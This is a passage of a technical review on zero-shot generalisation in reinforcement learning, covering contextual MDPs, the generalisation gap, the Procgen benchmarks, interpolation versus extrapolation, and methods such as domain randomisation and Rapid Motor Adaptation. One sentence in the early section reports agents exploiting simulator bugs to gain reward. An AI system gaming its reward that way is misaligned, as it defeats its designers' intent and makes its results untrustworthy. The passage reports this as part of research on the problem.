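# Zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning, and whether it prepares agents for qualitatively new situations

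## What zero-shot generalisation means, and what the surveys cover

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Zero-shot generalisation means that a trained agent performs well in environments it did not encounter in training, with no further training in them. To test this, researchers take a set of related environments, such as the levels of a video game or a simulated robot under various loads, train the agent on some of them and score it on others.

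Interest in zero-shot generalisation grew as researchers found that agents with high scores in one environment often failed in a slightly altered copy of it. There are now dozens of test environments and many training methods aimed at the problem. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that copes with unfamiliar levels of a familiar game is any better prepared for a different kind of situation, or for a world that keeps producing new situations. Part of the disagreement is about what the standard test measures, which depends on a few definitions.

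### Testing an agent where it trained

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which in a maze game is the layout of the walls and the position of everything inside them. The agent chooses an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. An *episode* is a run of steps from a starting state to an end point. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in every state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. To keep the return finite when a task has no natural end, researchers either stop counting after a fixed number of steps or give later rewards smaller and smaller weights.

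The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as (S, A, R, T, p): the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the transition function and the distribution of starting states. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not affect these probabilities. Often the agent sees only part of the state, for instance through a camera. The model is then a partially observable MDP, which adds a function that maps each state to an observation.

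For a long time, researchers commonly trained and tested an agent in the same MDP. Kirk and colleagues give the Atari games and the simulated bodies of the MuJoCo physics engine as examples. Image classifiers, by contrast, are tested on images held back from training, because a classifier can get every training image right by memorising the labels. An agent can memorise too. If the enemies in a game always appear in the same places at the same moments, a memorised string of moves earns as much as skill at dodging, so researchers can't tell from the score which one the agent has learned.

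Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained and scored in one environment do badly on even slightly adjusted versions of it, and often fail on random seeds not used in training. Jeen (2025) adds in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that agents learn to exploit weaknesses in their simulators for reward, and have exposed unknown bugs in the source code by doing so. The experiments in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* found that overfitting to individual levels correlated well with the mutual information between an agent's internal representation and its set of training levels, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

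### Contexts and the contextual MDP

Discussing unfamiliar environments requires a way to describe a whole collection of them. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP, which they take from earlier work and extend. Each environment has a *context*, written c, which may be a random seed, a label or a list of parameters. The full state consists of the context and the underlying state.

Each episode starts with a context c drawn from a distribution p(c) and a starting state drawn from a distribution that depends on c. The context stays the same until the episode ends, because the formal definition gives probability zero to every transition that changes c. The context can affect the rewards, transitions, starting states and observations, but not the set of actions. Fixing c at a single value gives one ordinary environment, called a *context-MDP*.

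In OpenAI's Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with levels generated from random seeds, each game is one contextual MDP and each seed is a context. Contexts can also be physical properties. In one task from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024), the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the context is the length of the pole and the strength of gravity. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the framework could also apply to medicine, with each patient as a context, because patients respond differently to treatment and yield different measurements. Treating a new patient would then mean generalising to a new context.

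Whether a quantity belongs in the context or the state is partly a modelling decision. Prasanna and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot. The mass of its load stays constant for the whole trip, so mass is context. Ground friction changes as the robot crosses different terrains, so friction belongs to the state, and the robot has to infer it from the speed that a given torque produces. A quantity that changes during an episode therefore cannot be context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap For Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the field for so far treating context as a single static thing. The fixity of contexts also underlies a broader objection about change over time.

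The definition does not specify whether the agent can see the context. If the context is hidden, the agent faces a partially observable problem even when it sees everything else. Prasanna and colleagues let their agent see it, arguing that a real robot can often sense things like the mass it carries. They also hope that lessons from this easier setting will help with the harder one, where the agent must infer the context from experience.

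### The objective and the generalisation gap

A test of zero-shot generalisation needs a contextual MDP and two sets of contexts drawn from it, a training set and a testing set. Write R(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over the contexts in a set C. The agent may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps, and the aim is to produce the policy with the highest value of

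J(π) = R(π, C_test).

Kirk and colleagues call this problem *zero-shot policy transfer*. In the standard Procgen protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, and its score is its average return over the full distribution of levels.

Alongside the test score, papers often report the *generalisation gap*:

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

Supervised learning defines the gap with the terms reversed, because it minimises a loss rather than maximising a return. Test return equals training return minus the gap, so an algorithm can do better on the test by raising training return while the gap holds steady, or by shrinking the gap. Kirk and colleagues observe that reinforcement-learning work not concerned with generalisation implicitly takes the first route, while work on generalisation mostly takes the second, sometimes lowering training return.

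The gap is easy to misread, as a toy example shows. Suppose every level of a game is a corridor ending in a fork. A coin worth 10 points lies in plain view on one side of the fork, and each level has its own wall pattern. Four policies might score as follows.

| Policy | Average return in training levels | Average return in testing levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random | 5 | 5 | 0 |
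| Memorises the right side for each wall pattern, guesses when the pattern is new | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Looks for the coin, goes wrong one time in five | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Memorises the training levels; elsewhere looks for the coin, goes wrong one time in ten | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The random policy has a gap of zero because it is equally bad everywhere. Judged by the gap alone, it ties with the policy that looks for the coin and beats the fourth policy, which has the best test score. Kirk and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compare overall test performance on specific kinds of problem first, and to use the gap as a secondary measure. When rewards in the training and test sets are on different scales, the size of the gap may mean little by itself, though it can still be used to compare algorithms. When the two sets are the same, the gap is zero by definition.

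They do see a use for the gap. Benchmark tasks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want these algorithms for, and the scores are sensitive to tuning. Someone about to use an algorithm in a new setting might therefore reasonably choose the one in the third row over the one in the fourth, because its test performance was closer to its training performance. That argument assumes that an algorithm with a small gap on one pair of context sets will also have a small gap on another, which doesn't follow from the definition and has to be tested.

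The definition also does not require the testing contexts to resemble the training contexts, so generalisation can be impossible. For example, the left-hand button could mean "forward" in every training context and "backward" in every testing context, with nothing to tell the agent of the switch. Kirk and colleagues think that the contextual MDP by itself almost certainly supports no formal guarantees about learning, and that any success must rest on further assumptions, stated or not. A common assumption, which holds in Procgen, is that the training and testing contexts are random samples from the same distribution. Researchers who transfer a policy from a simulator to a physical robot cannot assume this, because no simulator matches reality exactly.

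They conclude that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems rather than a single problem, and that methods that help with some of these problems may hurt with others. A score is evidence about a particular pair of context sets. Extending it to another pair requires an argument about how the two pairs are related, and researchers disagree about such arguments.

### What "zero-shot" forbids and what it allows

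The rule forbids training in the test environments or using data from them beforehand, but it allows the agent to adapt during a test episode. In Kirk and colleagues' formal definition, the policy's input is the whole history of observations and actions so far in the episode, not just the latest observation. A walking robot whose controller has a memory could detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and shorten its stride for the rest of the episode. It would lose what it had learned about the floor when the next episode began. Some methods depend on this kind of adaptation.

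This restriction distinguishes zero-shot generalisation from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning. In those settings, Jeen explains, the environment also changes between training and testing, but the agent typically gets several episodes to adjust to the new one. Prasanna and colleagues distinguish few-shot from zero-shot work in the same way, and in their zero-shot setting the agent also receives no reward signal at test time.

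Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons for such a strict rule. Current algorithms need too much experience and make too many dangerous mistakes to learn from scratch in the physical world, so most training will happen in simulation or on recorded data. Even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to be reasonably competent at the start. Where the stakes are high, someone may have to verify or audit the policy, which is expensive and would have to be repeated after every update. Kirk and colleagues regard work on zero-shot generalisation as mostly complementary to work on agents that never stop learning, though they allow that the two aims may sometimes conflict.

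*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* is a neighbouring field with a similar name. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a setting where only the reward function changes and the environment's dynamics stay the same. The agent trains without any reward relevant to its later tasks. At test time it receives a new reward function and must produce a good policy for it at once, without fine-tuning, planning or heavy computation. Kirk and colleagues' rules for zero-shot generalisation do allow planning, because they don't limit how a policy chooses its actions within the episode. Jeen uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" more loosely, to cover changes in reward and changes in dynamics. In his smart thermostat example, a controller trained to hold a residential building at 22°C has a new task if it must hold the building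 at 18°C, and new dynamics if it must hold an office at 22°C. Only the first change fits the narrower definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, but both can be cases of zero-shot generalisation, because a context may alter the rewards, the dynamics or both.

### The surveys

Kirk and colleagues released their survey as a preprint in 2021 and submitted it to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in August 2022. The journal published it in January 2023 as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2023). The word "zero-shot" was new to the title, but the preprint had also covered only policies that get no training in the test environments and no data from them.

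The survey leaves out multi-agent problems, such as beating opponents with unfamiliar strategies or cooperating with new teammates, although it includes work that uses several agents to enrich the training of one. It also leaves out theory, which Kirk and colleagues judged to be often quite disconnected from the practice and findings of deep reinforcement learning. Because it covers only zero-shot methods, it omits domain adaptation and much of meta-reinforcement learning. Even a useful algorithm that needed only ten minutes of practice in a new environment would be excluded.

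Kirk and colleagues explain how their survey differs from several older ones on related topics. Khetarpal and colleagues reviewed continual reinforcement learning, in which agents keep adapting to new tasks, but explicitly did not discuss the zero-shot case. Chen and Li briefly reviewed robust reinforcement learning, which trains for the worst case within a given range of errors in the model of the environment. Zhao and colleagues surveyed methods for moving from simulation to physical robots, some of which use data from the real setting. Surveys by Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues cover transfer learning, which generally assumes some extra training in the target environment.

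*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) is the closest in subject of the later surveys, but its scope is wider. It includes exploration, the tendency of learning algorithms to overestimate the value of actions, adversarial attacks on an agent's observations, and meta-reinforcement learning. Korkmaz classifies methods by what they modify: the training algorithm itself, the rewards, the observed states, the transition probabilities or the policy's choice of actions. Most of these modifications can also be used to test a normally trained policy, by applying them while it runs.

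Korkmaz also uses the word "generalisation" more broadly. *Base generalisation* is the difference in return, in a single MDP, between two policies trained for the same number of steps. It indicates how well an algorithm copes with unvisited states in an environment where it has trained. This is the older sense of the term in reinforcement learning, which Kirk and colleagues deliberately set aside in favour of unseen environments. A good result in this sense does not indicate how an agent will do in a new context.

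Other recent surveys cover part of the subject. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2024) reviews the use of structure in learning problems. Kirk and colleagues argue that without further assumptions of this kind, there is little basis for expecting generalisation to new contexts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the environments in which researchers train and evaluate agents and traces how these have changed, but does not focus on generalisation.

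## What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark for zero-shot generalisation consists of an environment and an evaluation protocol. The environment is a contextual MDP that contains all the levels or tasks. The protocol sets the training contexts, the testing contexts and the amount of training. Kirk and colleagues point out that every environment supports several protocols. With one driving simulator, a researcher could test an agent on new roads in familiar weather or on familiar roads in new weather, and the agent might do well on one test and badly on the other.

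### What varies from one context to the next

Kirk and colleagues found 55 environments suitable for testing zero-shot generalisation and sorted them by what the context changes. State variation changes the starting state, such as the layout of a maze. Observation variation changes how the same situation looks, for example through different colours or camera angles. Dynamics variation changes what the agent's actions do, and reward variation changes what earns points.

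| What the context changes | Environments | Environments in which it changes nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| State | 42 | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 1 |

The second column adds up to more than 55 because most environments vary several things. RWRL, a set of simulated control tasks, is the only environment that varies dynamics alone. Only CausalWorld, a simulated robot that manipulates blocks, makes it easy to test all four kinds of variation together.

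Layout and appearance are the most common kinds of variation because they are easy to change. Repainting a scene or rearranging its objects takes much less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is harder to design because the agent needs some indication of its current goal. If the red door gives the reward in one context and the blue door in another, and the two contexts look identical, no single policy can do well in both from the first attempt. The number of benchmarks for each kind of variation therefore reflects engineering effort and doesn't indicate which kinds matter most in use. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues ask for more benchmarks that vary the reward. Some later environments vary dynamics more widely. Kinetix, released in 2024, generates two-dimensional physics tasks in which even the agent's body can differ between tasks.

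### Procgen, step by step

Procgen is the most widely used of these benchmarks. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced its 16 games, which all use the same small colour image format as input and the same 15 actions. Each level's seed determines the layout, the artwork, and the positions and timing of objects. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Bossfight, the seed also sets the enemy's health and its sequence of attacks. Each game's aim and controls stay the same across levels, so Kirk and colleagues class Procgen as varying only state and observation.

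The standard protocol is Procgen's "easy" setting, which has 200 training levels and 25 million steps. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this setting, with levels 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited set from level 200 upward for testing. Researchers train a separate agent for each game.

Points mean different things in different games, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R before averaging over games:

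R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its observations blanked out. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs towards a coin worth 10 points, R_min is 5. An agent that sees nothing therefore reaches the coin in about half the levels, and a raw return of 5 is normalised to zero.

The benchmark also has a "hard" setting, with harder levels and longer training. Cobbe and colleagues trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps in this setting, but *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. Two scores labelled "hard" may therefore come from different experimental setups.

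### How many levels an agent needs

CoinRun is older than the rest of Procgen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used it to measure how test scores depend on the number of training levels. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. The coin is the only reward, so the score amounts to the percentage of levels completed. The average results with the better of their two main neural networks were as follows:

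| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The training score hardly changes, while the test score rises by more than 30 points. Judging by the training score alone, 100 levels would seem to be enough. The number of levels needed also depends on the network and the game. An older, smaller network scored only 87.6 on unseen levels after training on 16,000 others. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, Cobbe and colleagues needed 64,000 training levels to bring the gap between training and test scores below one point.

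The Procgen experiments extended this to all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, enlarging it also raised scores on the training levels. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the training set grows. The researchers attribute the difference to the mix of easy and difficult levels, which acts as an unplanned curriculum because skills learned on one level help the agent on others.

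The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari games. Agents always started from the first level and moved on only after completing the current one. In most games they became competent at the early levels, but their scores collapsed when the levels came in random order. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

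Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels for the hard setting because these curves show generalisation beginning at about that number. With far fewer levels every method would score poorly, and far more would hide the differences between methods. A Procgen score therefore measures how well a training method produces general skill from a deliberately small sample of levels.

### Recent scores, and what chance would score

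The highest overall results still fall well short of the maximum. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, reported a mean normalised test score of 0.64 on the easy protocol, up from 0.42 for the method they started from. They gave the agent its last 16 screen images instead of one and used a wider network that processes images across time as well as space. To their knowledge, this matched or beat the best published results. A smaller version of the same changes gave no comparable benefit to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual baseline in Procgen studies, and hurt it in some games. The gain therefore depends partly on the training algorithm. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect varied enough experience to make use of a larger network.

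In 2025, Trumpp and colleagues modified the standard network to average each visual feature over the whole image, instead of keeping a separate value for every position. Across all 16 games, their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. The advantage was greatest in games where the camera does not follow the player, so that objects appear all over the screen. When the researchers shifted the objects in an image, their network's choice of action changed much less than the standard network's. This improves generalisation, but the gain looks specific to benchmarks where objects often change position. It would not obviously help an agent that faces a new level of friction.

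Training scores are also a poor guide to performance on unseen levels when agents learn by imitation. In one experiment from *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), two policies learned Maze from recordings of play on 200 levels, and both came close to the maximum score on those levels. With further training, one kept improving on unseen levels while the other got slightly worse.

An average over games can also hide games in which the agent has learned nothing that measurably transfers to new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents in eight games with a player that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. On unseen levels, the agents clearly beat the random player in five games, and the results were inconclusive in two. In the eighth, Heist, where the player needs coloured keys to reach a gem, the trained agents completed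 about 29% of unseen levels and the random player about 32%, a difference well within chance. Longer training, with some other settings also changed, raised the agents' average return on their 200 training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but their return on unseen levels stayed at 3.00, against 3.15.

Keshari also showed that a score depends on whether the tester draws each action according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play earned 1.17. Keshari also inspected the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested on unseen levels, and all eleven drew actions by probability for agents of this type, nine of them without any explicit choice at that point in the code.

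These agents were weak, with a mean normalised test score of 0.19. Most trained for only 8 million steps, without a reward adjustment that the original experiments used. The study therefore provides little evidence of how good a Procgen agent can become. The Heist result is probably not specific to this set-up, though, since Keshari reads the original paper's Heist curve as ending near 2 on unseen levels, which is no better than random play.

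### Why seeds alone cannot isolate a factor

In Procgen and similar environments, the researcher chooses a seed and the generator decides everything else. The only real choice left in the protocol is how many levels to train on, and Kirk and colleagues distinguish three options:

- **One training level, with tests on the full distribution.** They found no purely seed-based benchmark of this kind, probably because it would be too hard.
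- **A small set of training levels, with tests on the full distribution.** Procgen works this way. The set has to be small enough that an agent can master it and still do badly elsewhere.
- **All levels except a few that the researcher holds back for testing.** This is common in environments built for other purposes, such as the NetHack Learning Environment, based on the dungeon game NetHack.

Testing an agent on a few held-back levels guards against memorisation, but it is otherwise a weak test because the agent has trained on such a wide sample of levels. Kirk and colleagues still think the whole field of reinforcement learning should adopt it instead of the old habit of testing agents in their training environment.

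Kirk and colleagues criticise seed-based benchmarks because changing the seed does not isolate any one factor of variation. Suppose that a CoinRun agent fails on a quarter of unseen levels. The cause might be different backgrounds, longer levels or unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles, all of which change together whenever the seed changes. Separating these factors would require labelling the levels one by one or working out how the generator sets each factor, and setting a factor to a chosen value often takes even more work. It is also hard to check that a test level contains a combination that is new to the agent. Kirk and colleagues conclude that seed-based benchmarks can track general progress but are poor tools for work on specific weaknesses.

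They recommend combining procedural generation, which is often the only practical way to produce a wide variety of layouts, with factors that the researcher can set directly. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, generates its floor plans but lets the researcher control their visual style. In MiniHack, a toolkit built on NetHack, the researcher can describe a level in as much detail as needed and leave the rest to the generator.

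### Friction and gravity, a worked example

Once researchers can set the factors, they can decide exactly how a test context differs from the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity, on scales where 1 is the reference value. During training, one factor varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Plotted with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two sides of a square that meet at the corner (1, 1).

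| Test context (f, g) | Relation to training | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | On one of the two sides | Interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Each value appeared in training, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) | Each value appeared in training, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Friction is below the trained range | Extrapolation |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Both values are above the trained range | Extrapolation |

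In their survey's general definition, Kirk and colleagues say that combinatorial interpolation covers the convex hull of the training contexts, meaning every point on a straight line between two of them. Here the hull is only the triangle where f + g is at least 1.5, which excludes both of their examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). The examples fit if the term covers any new combination of trained values, which gives the whole square.

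A combination of familiar values can have an unfamiliar effect. For example, a sliding robot that has to stop before a wall decelerates in proportion to friction times gravity. In training, one factor is always 1 and the other is at least 0.5, so the product never falls below 0.5. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and the robot needs twice the stopping distance of its worst training case, even though friction and gravity are each within their trained ranges. Kirk and colleagues note that generalisation would be easier if the two factors had varied together in training, because the agent in their example has no chance to learn that both can change at once.

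Some protocols train an agent in a single context and test it in many. Kirk and colleagues find that these benchmarks mostly vary appearance, such as colours or camera positions. The benchmarks are usually motivated by robotics, where an agent trained in one simulator has to work in real rooms that all look different.

### Which tests are harder

Kirk and colleagues also rank tests by the difficulty they expect, building on earlier work by Ke and colleagues. The ranking depends on whether a factor has a natural order. Friction has one, as does the number of enemies in a level. Colour schemes and types of enemy usually don't. From easiest to hardest, the order is:

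1. Interpolation on an ordered factor, such as friction of 0.7 after training on values below and above it.
2. Interpolation on an unordered factor, which means a seen value in a new combination, such as a familiar type of enemy in a layout where it has never appeared.
3. Extrapolation on an ordered factor, such as friction of 0.2 after training between 0.5 and 1.
4. Extrapolation on an unordered factor, such as a type of enemy that the agent has never met.

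Friction values lie on a scale, so an agent may be able to handle an unseen value by continuing a trend from the trained ones. Enemy types have no such order, so an unseen type might be harmless or deadly, and experience with other types may not help.

A test gets harder as more factors go outside their trained ranges at once, and easier when training covers a wider range or more contexts. Extra training steps in the same contexts help only up to a point, because they add little variety. Kirk and colleagues think standard methods are unlikely to succeed at all on tests that involve extrapolation without something more, such as experience from related environments, built-in assumptions about how things vary, or adaptation within an episode.

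They offer this as a partial ordering, based on reasoning rather than on an experiment comparing the four types. The sliding robot shows why it can't be strict. Friction of 0.45 with normal gravity counts as extrapolation, but the robot's deceleration is only slightly below the trained range. The combination (0.5, 0.5) counts as combinatorial interpolation, but its deceleration is much further from that range. The ranking also assumes that the factor is already on the designer's list, so it has no obvious place for a new factor, such as wind in a game that never had any.

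### What a high score supports

A high Procgen test score is good evidence that a method can train an agent on a few hundred levels of a game to play new levels from the same generator. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) fairly describes these as "unseen levels with the same underlying mechanics". The evidence is stronger if the researchers also report how the agent chose its actions, and the scores of random play and a blind agent on the same levels.

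A high average over the 16 games is evidence about the training method rather than about one versatile agent, because each agent trains on only one game. The Heist result suggests that a method can have a high average without producing a competent agent for every game.

Controllable benchmarks make it easier to identify why an agent succeeds or fails, but only for the factors and values tested. If an agent succeeds at friction 0.2, inferring that it would also succeed at 0.05 or under different gravity requires an assumption about how its behaviour changes with those factors.

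Even within the tested range, agents that have learned different behaviours can earn the same high score. In every level of the original CoinRun, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that seeks coins scores the same as one that just runs right. Researchers could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

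## The case for preparing agents for known kinds of variation

Kirk and colleagues base their case for zero-shot generalisation on where agents will have to work and on what designers can achieve once they specify how those settings differ from the training environments.

### Competence on arrival

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, point out that the A1, a four-legged robot, would fall often and damage itself if it stepped onto rocks without suitable experience. They think that gathering even three to five minutes of walking data on new ground may be infeasible, and an earlier method that adapted a walking controller through real-world trials needed four to eight minutes. The robot therefore has to learn in simulation and walk properly on its first attempt.

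Kirk and colleagues see the same problem outside robotics. In medicine there may be no adequate simulator, and the agent would probably have to learn from records of past treatment. Developers may be able to train a self-driving car only in certain cities or a limited range of weather, yet it has to be safe on its first day elsewhere.

Their other argument for a fixed policy is that it needs only one audit. This argument is weaker for an agent with a memory, because the agent's behaviour depends on what it has observed during the episode, even though its parameters stay the same. An auditor would also have to examine how the agent adapts.

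The zero-shot rule is stricter than many real situations require. Kirk and colleagues think developers will often be able to relax it, for instance by collecting a little data in the deployment setting. They defend the strict version as a common starting point, because a method that works without such data can serve as a base for one that uses it.

### Stating what varies

Kirk and colleagues warn that a method may help with some problems and hurt with others. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), which says that all search and optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that gains on some problems must lose on others. Kirk and colleagues expect something similar to hold for generalisation, but they don't prove it.

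Which of two agents generalises better depends on what changes between training and testing. Suppose one agent has learned to ignore colour and another attends to it. The first will cope when someone repaints the rooms, but it will fail where colour shows which door hides the reward. The second may have the opposite strengths.

Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state the assumption that a method builds in, explain how it helps on the chosen benchmark, and discuss where it could do harm. Most methods they review either make training environments more like test environments or help the agent handle the remaining differences.

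### Making training resemble the test

Data augmentation changes what the agent sees without changing the task. The training program makes altered copies of images the agent has collected, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours. It can use the copies as extra training data, and can also penalise the agent whenever its action probabilities for a copy differ from those for the original.

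Augmentation works only if the best action is the same before and after the alteration. Recolouring a maze usually leaves the best action unchanged, but mirroring it may change the best move from left to right. The alterations also have to resemble the differences that the agent will meet later, which is one reason why augmentation mostly addresses changes of appearance. Changing the colours in a picture is easy, but no simple edit shows the agent how a heavier load would move.

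Kirk and colleagues report that several augmentation methods raised both training and test scores in CoinRun or Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues compared augmentation in CoinRun with general techniques for reducing overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Every technique helped, but combining them all helped only slightly more than using one. Kirk and colleagues infer that many of them address the same causes of failure.

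Augmentation is harder to apply in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because an agent collects its own training data. If altered images make it act badly, it also gathers worse experience. SECANT, a method from 2021, avoids this by training one agent on mildly altered images, then training a second to copy it on strongly altered ones.

Domain randomisation varies the environment itself. The designer lists parameters such as friction and mass, gives each a range, and draws new values from these ranges during training, in the hope that the real setting lies somewhere inside them. If R(π, c) is the average return of policy π in context c, and p is the distribution from which the contexts come, the agent learns to maximise

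E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p.

Prasanna and colleagues measured the effect of varying pole length during training in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with agents that saw only images. One agent trained on a single pole length, 0.5, and another on 100 lengths drawn from the range 0.35 to 0.75. The researchers scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is roughly what an agent achieves when it trains in the test context itself. On poles within the range, randomisation raised the score from 0.68 to 1.00. On poles outside it, as short as 0.1 or as long as 1.0, randomisation raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.17.

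Designers can widen the ranges, but Kirk and colleagues note that learning becomes slower and harder as the variety increases. Kumar and colleagues add that a policy that must suit every setting at once tends to be too cautious in each. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI described in 2019, addresses the difficulty of learning by widening the ranges as the agent improves. Kumar and colleagues also made their simulated loads and surfaces harder over time, but on a fixed schedule that did not depend on the robot's performance. In both cases the designer still chooses which parameters to vary, and critics object that nobody can foresee all the ones that matter. Some newer methods generate whole training environments automatically.

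### Training for the worst case

An agent can have a high average return and still fail badly in a rare context. Robust reinforcement learning therefore replaces the average with the minimum over a set U of possible contexts:

max over π of [ min over c in U of R(π, c) ].

Suppose that a walking robot has a choice of two gaits, with these invented returns:

| Gait | Dry floor | Wet floor | Ice | Average | Worst case |
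|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 90 | 10 | 67 | 10 |
| Careful | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 | 50 |

Domain randomisation would favour the fast gait if the three floors were equally common, whereas the worst-case objective favours the careful gait, which scores 40 points lower than the fast one on dry floors.

Researchers can rarely check every context in U, so they need a way to find the worst one. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a second agent learns to apply the disturbances that hurt the first agent most. Another method defines U as all transition functions within a chosen distance of the training one. Kirk and colleagues also cite Mankowitz and colleagues, who added a worst-case objective to an existing algorithm and improved its results on RWRL, the benchmark that varies only dynamics.

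The worst-case objective requires no probabilities for the contexts, so it suits a designer who can list the dangers but can't say how likely they are. The results still depend heavily on which contexts are listed. A robot gets no protection on ice if the list leaves it out, and including wildly implausible floors makes the robot so cautious that it hardly moves.

### Learning which features to ignore

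When a designer has examples of different environments but can't say which features matter, the agent may be able to learn this by comparing the examples.

In the earlier game, a coin lies on one side of a fork. Blue walls usually mean that the coin is on the left in some training levels and on the right in others, while the coin's visible position is a reliable guide in all of them. If the first type of level is more common, an agent that pools all its experience may still learn to turn left at blue walls. A method for learning invariances instead looks for features on which the same rule for choosing actions is best in every training environment. The coin's position meets this condition but wall colour does not, so the agent learns to disregard the walls.

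Sonar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2020. According to Kirk and colleagues, it did better than PPO in several environments where appearance or dynamics varied. The same year, Bertrán and colleagues instead trained separate policies on subsets of the training levels and combined them, so that quirks of individual levels would tend to cancel out. On CoinRun, this beat standard techniques for reducing overfitting.

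These methods work only if the misleading feature varies during training. If blue walls meant "left" in every training level, the wall colour would look as reliable as the coin. Kirk and colleagues say that what varies within the training contexts must be "the same as the factors of variation between the training and testing contexts", and that the test values must not be far from the trained ones. The original CoinRun levels fail this condition for the coin's position, so comparing more of them can't teach an agent to seek the coin instead of running right.

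### Estimating the context during the episode

An agent should not ignore a factor if the best action depends on it. A robot should walk differently on ice and on concrete, so it needs some estimate of how slippery the ground is.

One approach is to give the agent a memory that it learns to use. RL², a method from 2016, uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. During training, the network keeps this state over several episodes in the same environment, so it learns to use early experience to improve its later actions. Researchers designed RL² to adapt over several episodes, but Kirk and colleagues note that it can often adapt within one, as the zero-shot rule requires.

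Kumar and colleagues separate the estimate from the walking skill. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two training phases, both in simulation.

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. A small network compresses them to eight, and the walking policy receives these eight numbers along with the robot's joint readings and its last action. The policy and the small network learn together by trial and error over 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer.
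2. A physical robot has no direct access to the 17 numbers. A second network, the adaptation module, therefore learns to reproduce the eight compressed numbers from the last half-second of readings and actions. It can do so because the legs don't move exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the load and the ground. The simulator knows the right answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

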